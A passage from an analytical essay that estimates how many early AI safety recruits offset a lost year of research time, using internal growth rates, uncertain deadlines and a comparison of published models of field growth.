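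This change raises the value of late recruits relative to early ones. If a third of the growth is internal and every year counts equally, an early recruit is worth about five and a half people who join three years before the deadline. That number drops to about three if the value of research rises tenfold, because much of the early recruit's own work comes in the years when research is worth least.

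A counterargument favours early recruits. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI might help researchers. If AI simply adds its own work to theirs, much of what people do today will hardly matter. If it multiplies what they can do, expertise built today will be worth ten times as much when AI systems do most of the research and people direct them. The early years would then be valuable as preparation, even if nobody ever used the papers written in them. If expertise grows in proportion to experience, a person with twelve years in the field would get four times as much out of the final stretch as a person with three, the same ratio as if every year had counted equally.

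Christiano's view also makes it matter which year is lost. He wrote that losing a year now and getting half a year back later would break even if later years are twice as good. On this view, it would probably have been better to build GPT-3 in 2010, because the world would have had longer to respond while capabilities grew more slowly. He thought faster progress switched from good to bad around GPT-3, but he also thought he might later judge that even faster progress in 2023 had been beneficial. Conjecture put the switch around GPT-2. Both models came after DeepMind and OpenAI were founded, so if Christiano is right, some of the speed-up that people blame on the early effort did no harm.

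Bostrom (2026) reaches a related conclusion by considering the interests of people who already exist. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Someone who expects such a pause should count it as part of the research time before the deadline. It might be the most valuable part, and losing a year in 2015 wouldn't shorten it.

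### What else happens in a year

N(T) counts only safety researchers, but other people use the time too. Governments write rules, companies improve their security, and the public learns what AI can do. A comment on the Conjecture post includes this in a rough estimate of how much harm safety research does by advancing AI. It multiplies three numbers:

- Safety researchers are 1 to 10% of all AI researchers.
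- They speed up AI about 10% as much as they would if they tried.
- Speeding up AI by a month does about ten times as much harm as a month's worth of extra safety research does good.

The product is 1 to 10%, so the side effects cancel up to a tenth of the value of safety research. The commenter then lowered the estimate to about 1%, because researchers cause only part of the progress in AI. Other people in the field would put the second number at 100% or even 1,000%, which would change the conclusion completely.

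The multiplier is ten if the safety field's own work is only a tenth of the useful preparation that a year brings. Losing a year in the example then means losing 6,000 researcher-years instead of 600, and every exchange rate rises tenfold. If a third of the growth is internal, it would take 330 recruits to make up for the year. The commenter thought the multiplier had been much lower than ten in the past, when hardly anyone was preparing, and would rise as the world responded. Bergal's doubt that society would have used extra years well is a reason to choose a low value, at least for years gained before about 2020.

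The same arithmetic applies in reverse to people who try to slow AI down. Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, proposed that safety researchers spend more of their effort on this. Linch replied in a comment that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities, so an average person would achieve 100 times less by buying time than by doing research. Cancelling out the work of one of the 30,000 for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, in which 300 researchers can do a hundredth of a researcher-year of work.

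But the field will use the extra time at the end. If the field grows tenfold by the deadline, the delay is worth a tenth of a researcher-year. If work near the end is also worth ten times as much as work today, the delay is worth about as much as a year of research done now. This assumes, as in the exponential model of capabilities, that a short delay today is still the same length at the end. Linch's figures were rough, and the researcher's side of the comparison also needs a multiplier, but the factor of 100 becomes much smaller once both sides use the field's size and usefulness at the time the work is done.

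### How published models treat recruits' recruits

Most published models of AI safety work either leave out compounding or assume a rate for it.

Stephen McAleese's paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the value of delaying superintelligent AI by a year. He guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and estimates that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. He puts the yearly risk from asteroids, nuclear war and similar dangers at only about 0.003%, so a delay would be worthwhile if those were the only other risks. Including risks from future technologies, such as engineered pandemics, makes the comparison much closer.

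McAleese guesses that the growing number of researchers, the increasing relevance of their work and the exhaustion of easy problems combine into roughly steady progress. That may be a reasonable average, but it gives a year the same value whether 60 or 600 people are working. The paper therefore provides a way to value a year but not a recruit, with or without a multiplier.

Cotton-Barratt's two models, one without compounding and one in which all growth comes from earlier work, correspond to the two outer columns of the tables above. He designed them to err in opposite directions and calls the second model's assumptions "probably unrealistic", but he gives no evidence about where the truth lies between them.

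In Cook and Corlouer's main model, money always grows in proportion to the capital that funders already have, which corresponds to an internal share of 100%. They acknowledge that this fits badly when most growth comes from new donors arriving with large fortunes. After early experiments with a separate inflow of funders, they doubted that including one would change their advice much.

Their starting rate of 20% a year shows the danger of using observed growth. They inferred it from the growth of effective altruism's wealth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, but $17 billion of the 2022 total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the post. Without his wealth, growth would have been about 6% a year.

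They also built an alternate model that comes closer to a field-growth multiplier. In it, a funder has a stock of "things that grow", including people, skills, trust and some types of knowledge, and can use it up to do work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The stock grows by 40% a year at first, falling to 20%. The best plan is to use no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first if the median date for AGI is 2040 or later, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. If people alone multiplied at the stock's growth rates, between 4 and 14 recruits would replace the lost year in the example. The growth rates are Cook's guesses, and he says he thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

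Neither model includes the possibility that the funder's own spending brings AI closer, though Cook and Corlouer mention this as a limitation. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a similar model, but its recommended spending never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is expected soon, while the recommended spending in Cook and Corlouer's model is often much higher. The paper's model treats all safety research donors as one group whose savings earn a return, so there too money compounds but the number of people does not.

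Estimates of the value of a single career usually leave out recruits. In 2026 a university student published a calculator that compares a career in AI safety with donations to global health charities. It multiplies the chance of an AI catastrophe by the effect of research, which it assumes cuts the risk by 5% each time the total work done doubles. It also allows for beginners' low output and assumes a 30% chance that nobody equally good would fill the post. It has no term for the people a researcher might train or persuade.

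A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety then pointed out that the calculator gave the group's risk estimate as 0.75% instead of 25%, and that it cited a forecast the group had never made. The student now endorses the calculation only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Correcting the risk estimate would multiply the result by about 33, a far larger change than any multiplier in the example would make.

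The 5% cut in risk per doubling is also a guess, but it can be used to check McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year. Losing the final year in the example removes about 19% of all the work the field would have done, or nearly a third of a doubling. If the risk starts at 50%, that loss raises it by about 0.8 percentage points, or 1.6 if each doubling cuts the risk by 10%. McAleese's estimate falls between the two. All these numbers come from intuition, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

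| Model | What compounds | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | Nothing explicitly | A guess of one point of risk a year covers growth |
| Cotton-Barratt, first model | Nothing | Deliberate extreme |
| Cotton-Barratt, second model | All work on the problem | Deliberate extreme |
| Cook and Corlouer, main model | Money, at 20% falling to 8.5% | Past wealth of donors and stock-market returns |
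| Cook and Corlouer, alternate model | People, skills, knowledge and trust, at 40% falling to 20% | Guess |
| Student's career calculator | Nothing | Not applicable |

None of them estimates the internal growth rate from evidence about how people joined the field.

### Rules for a model that includes compounding

A model of early recruits should use the internal growth rate, not the observed one. In the example, using 21% instead of 5 to 10% would lower the exchange rate from between 27 and 37 to 13, making the early effort look two to three times as good as it was. Anyone who takes the internal rate from surveys should also divide the credit for each recruit among the influences on that person before adding up recruits.

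Compounding has to stop at the deadline, and when the deadline is uncertain, putting its average date into the formula can give the wrong exchange rate. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come in six years or in eighteen. The average is twelve years, which gives an exchange rate of 33 if a third of the growth is internal. But on average across the two cases, losing the last year removes about 1,040 researcher-years and a recruit adds about 21, so the right figure is 51. The late deadline has more influence on the result because the field is so much larger by then. Someone who thinks that work before an early deadline is worth more, as Cotton-Barratt does, should give the early case more weight when averaging.

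A model also needs to count both the good and the harm that recruits do, but only once each. If two in every hundred recruits do capabilities work, and each of their years cancels ten years of safety research, a recruit's net yield falls by 22% and the exchange rate rises from 33 to 43. However, if the lost year resulted from what those people did at the AI companies, the model already includes their harm, and subtracting it from the multiplier would count it twice. It is safer to count the effects of named founders and companies as part of the lost time, and to subtract harm from the multiplier only for the ordinary recruits who follow.

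Finally, the result should be a range, with the assumptions behind each end. In the example, internal growth of 5 to 10% gives 27 to 37 recruits if outsiders join on fixed dates, and 16 or 17 if they and the technology both arrive a year early. A tenfold rise in the value of late work roughly doubles the first range, and counting everything else society does in a year could multiply it by ten.

It can be easier to work backwards from the break-even point to the growth rate it requires. If the early effort lost the field a year and brought in 40 people at the start, each has to lead to 15 researcher-years for the field to break even, which takes internal growth of just under 4% a year. If it brought in 20 people, each has to lead to 30, which takes more than 14%. People who disagree about the early effort can then debate whether the required rate is plausible and how many people the effort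 brought in.
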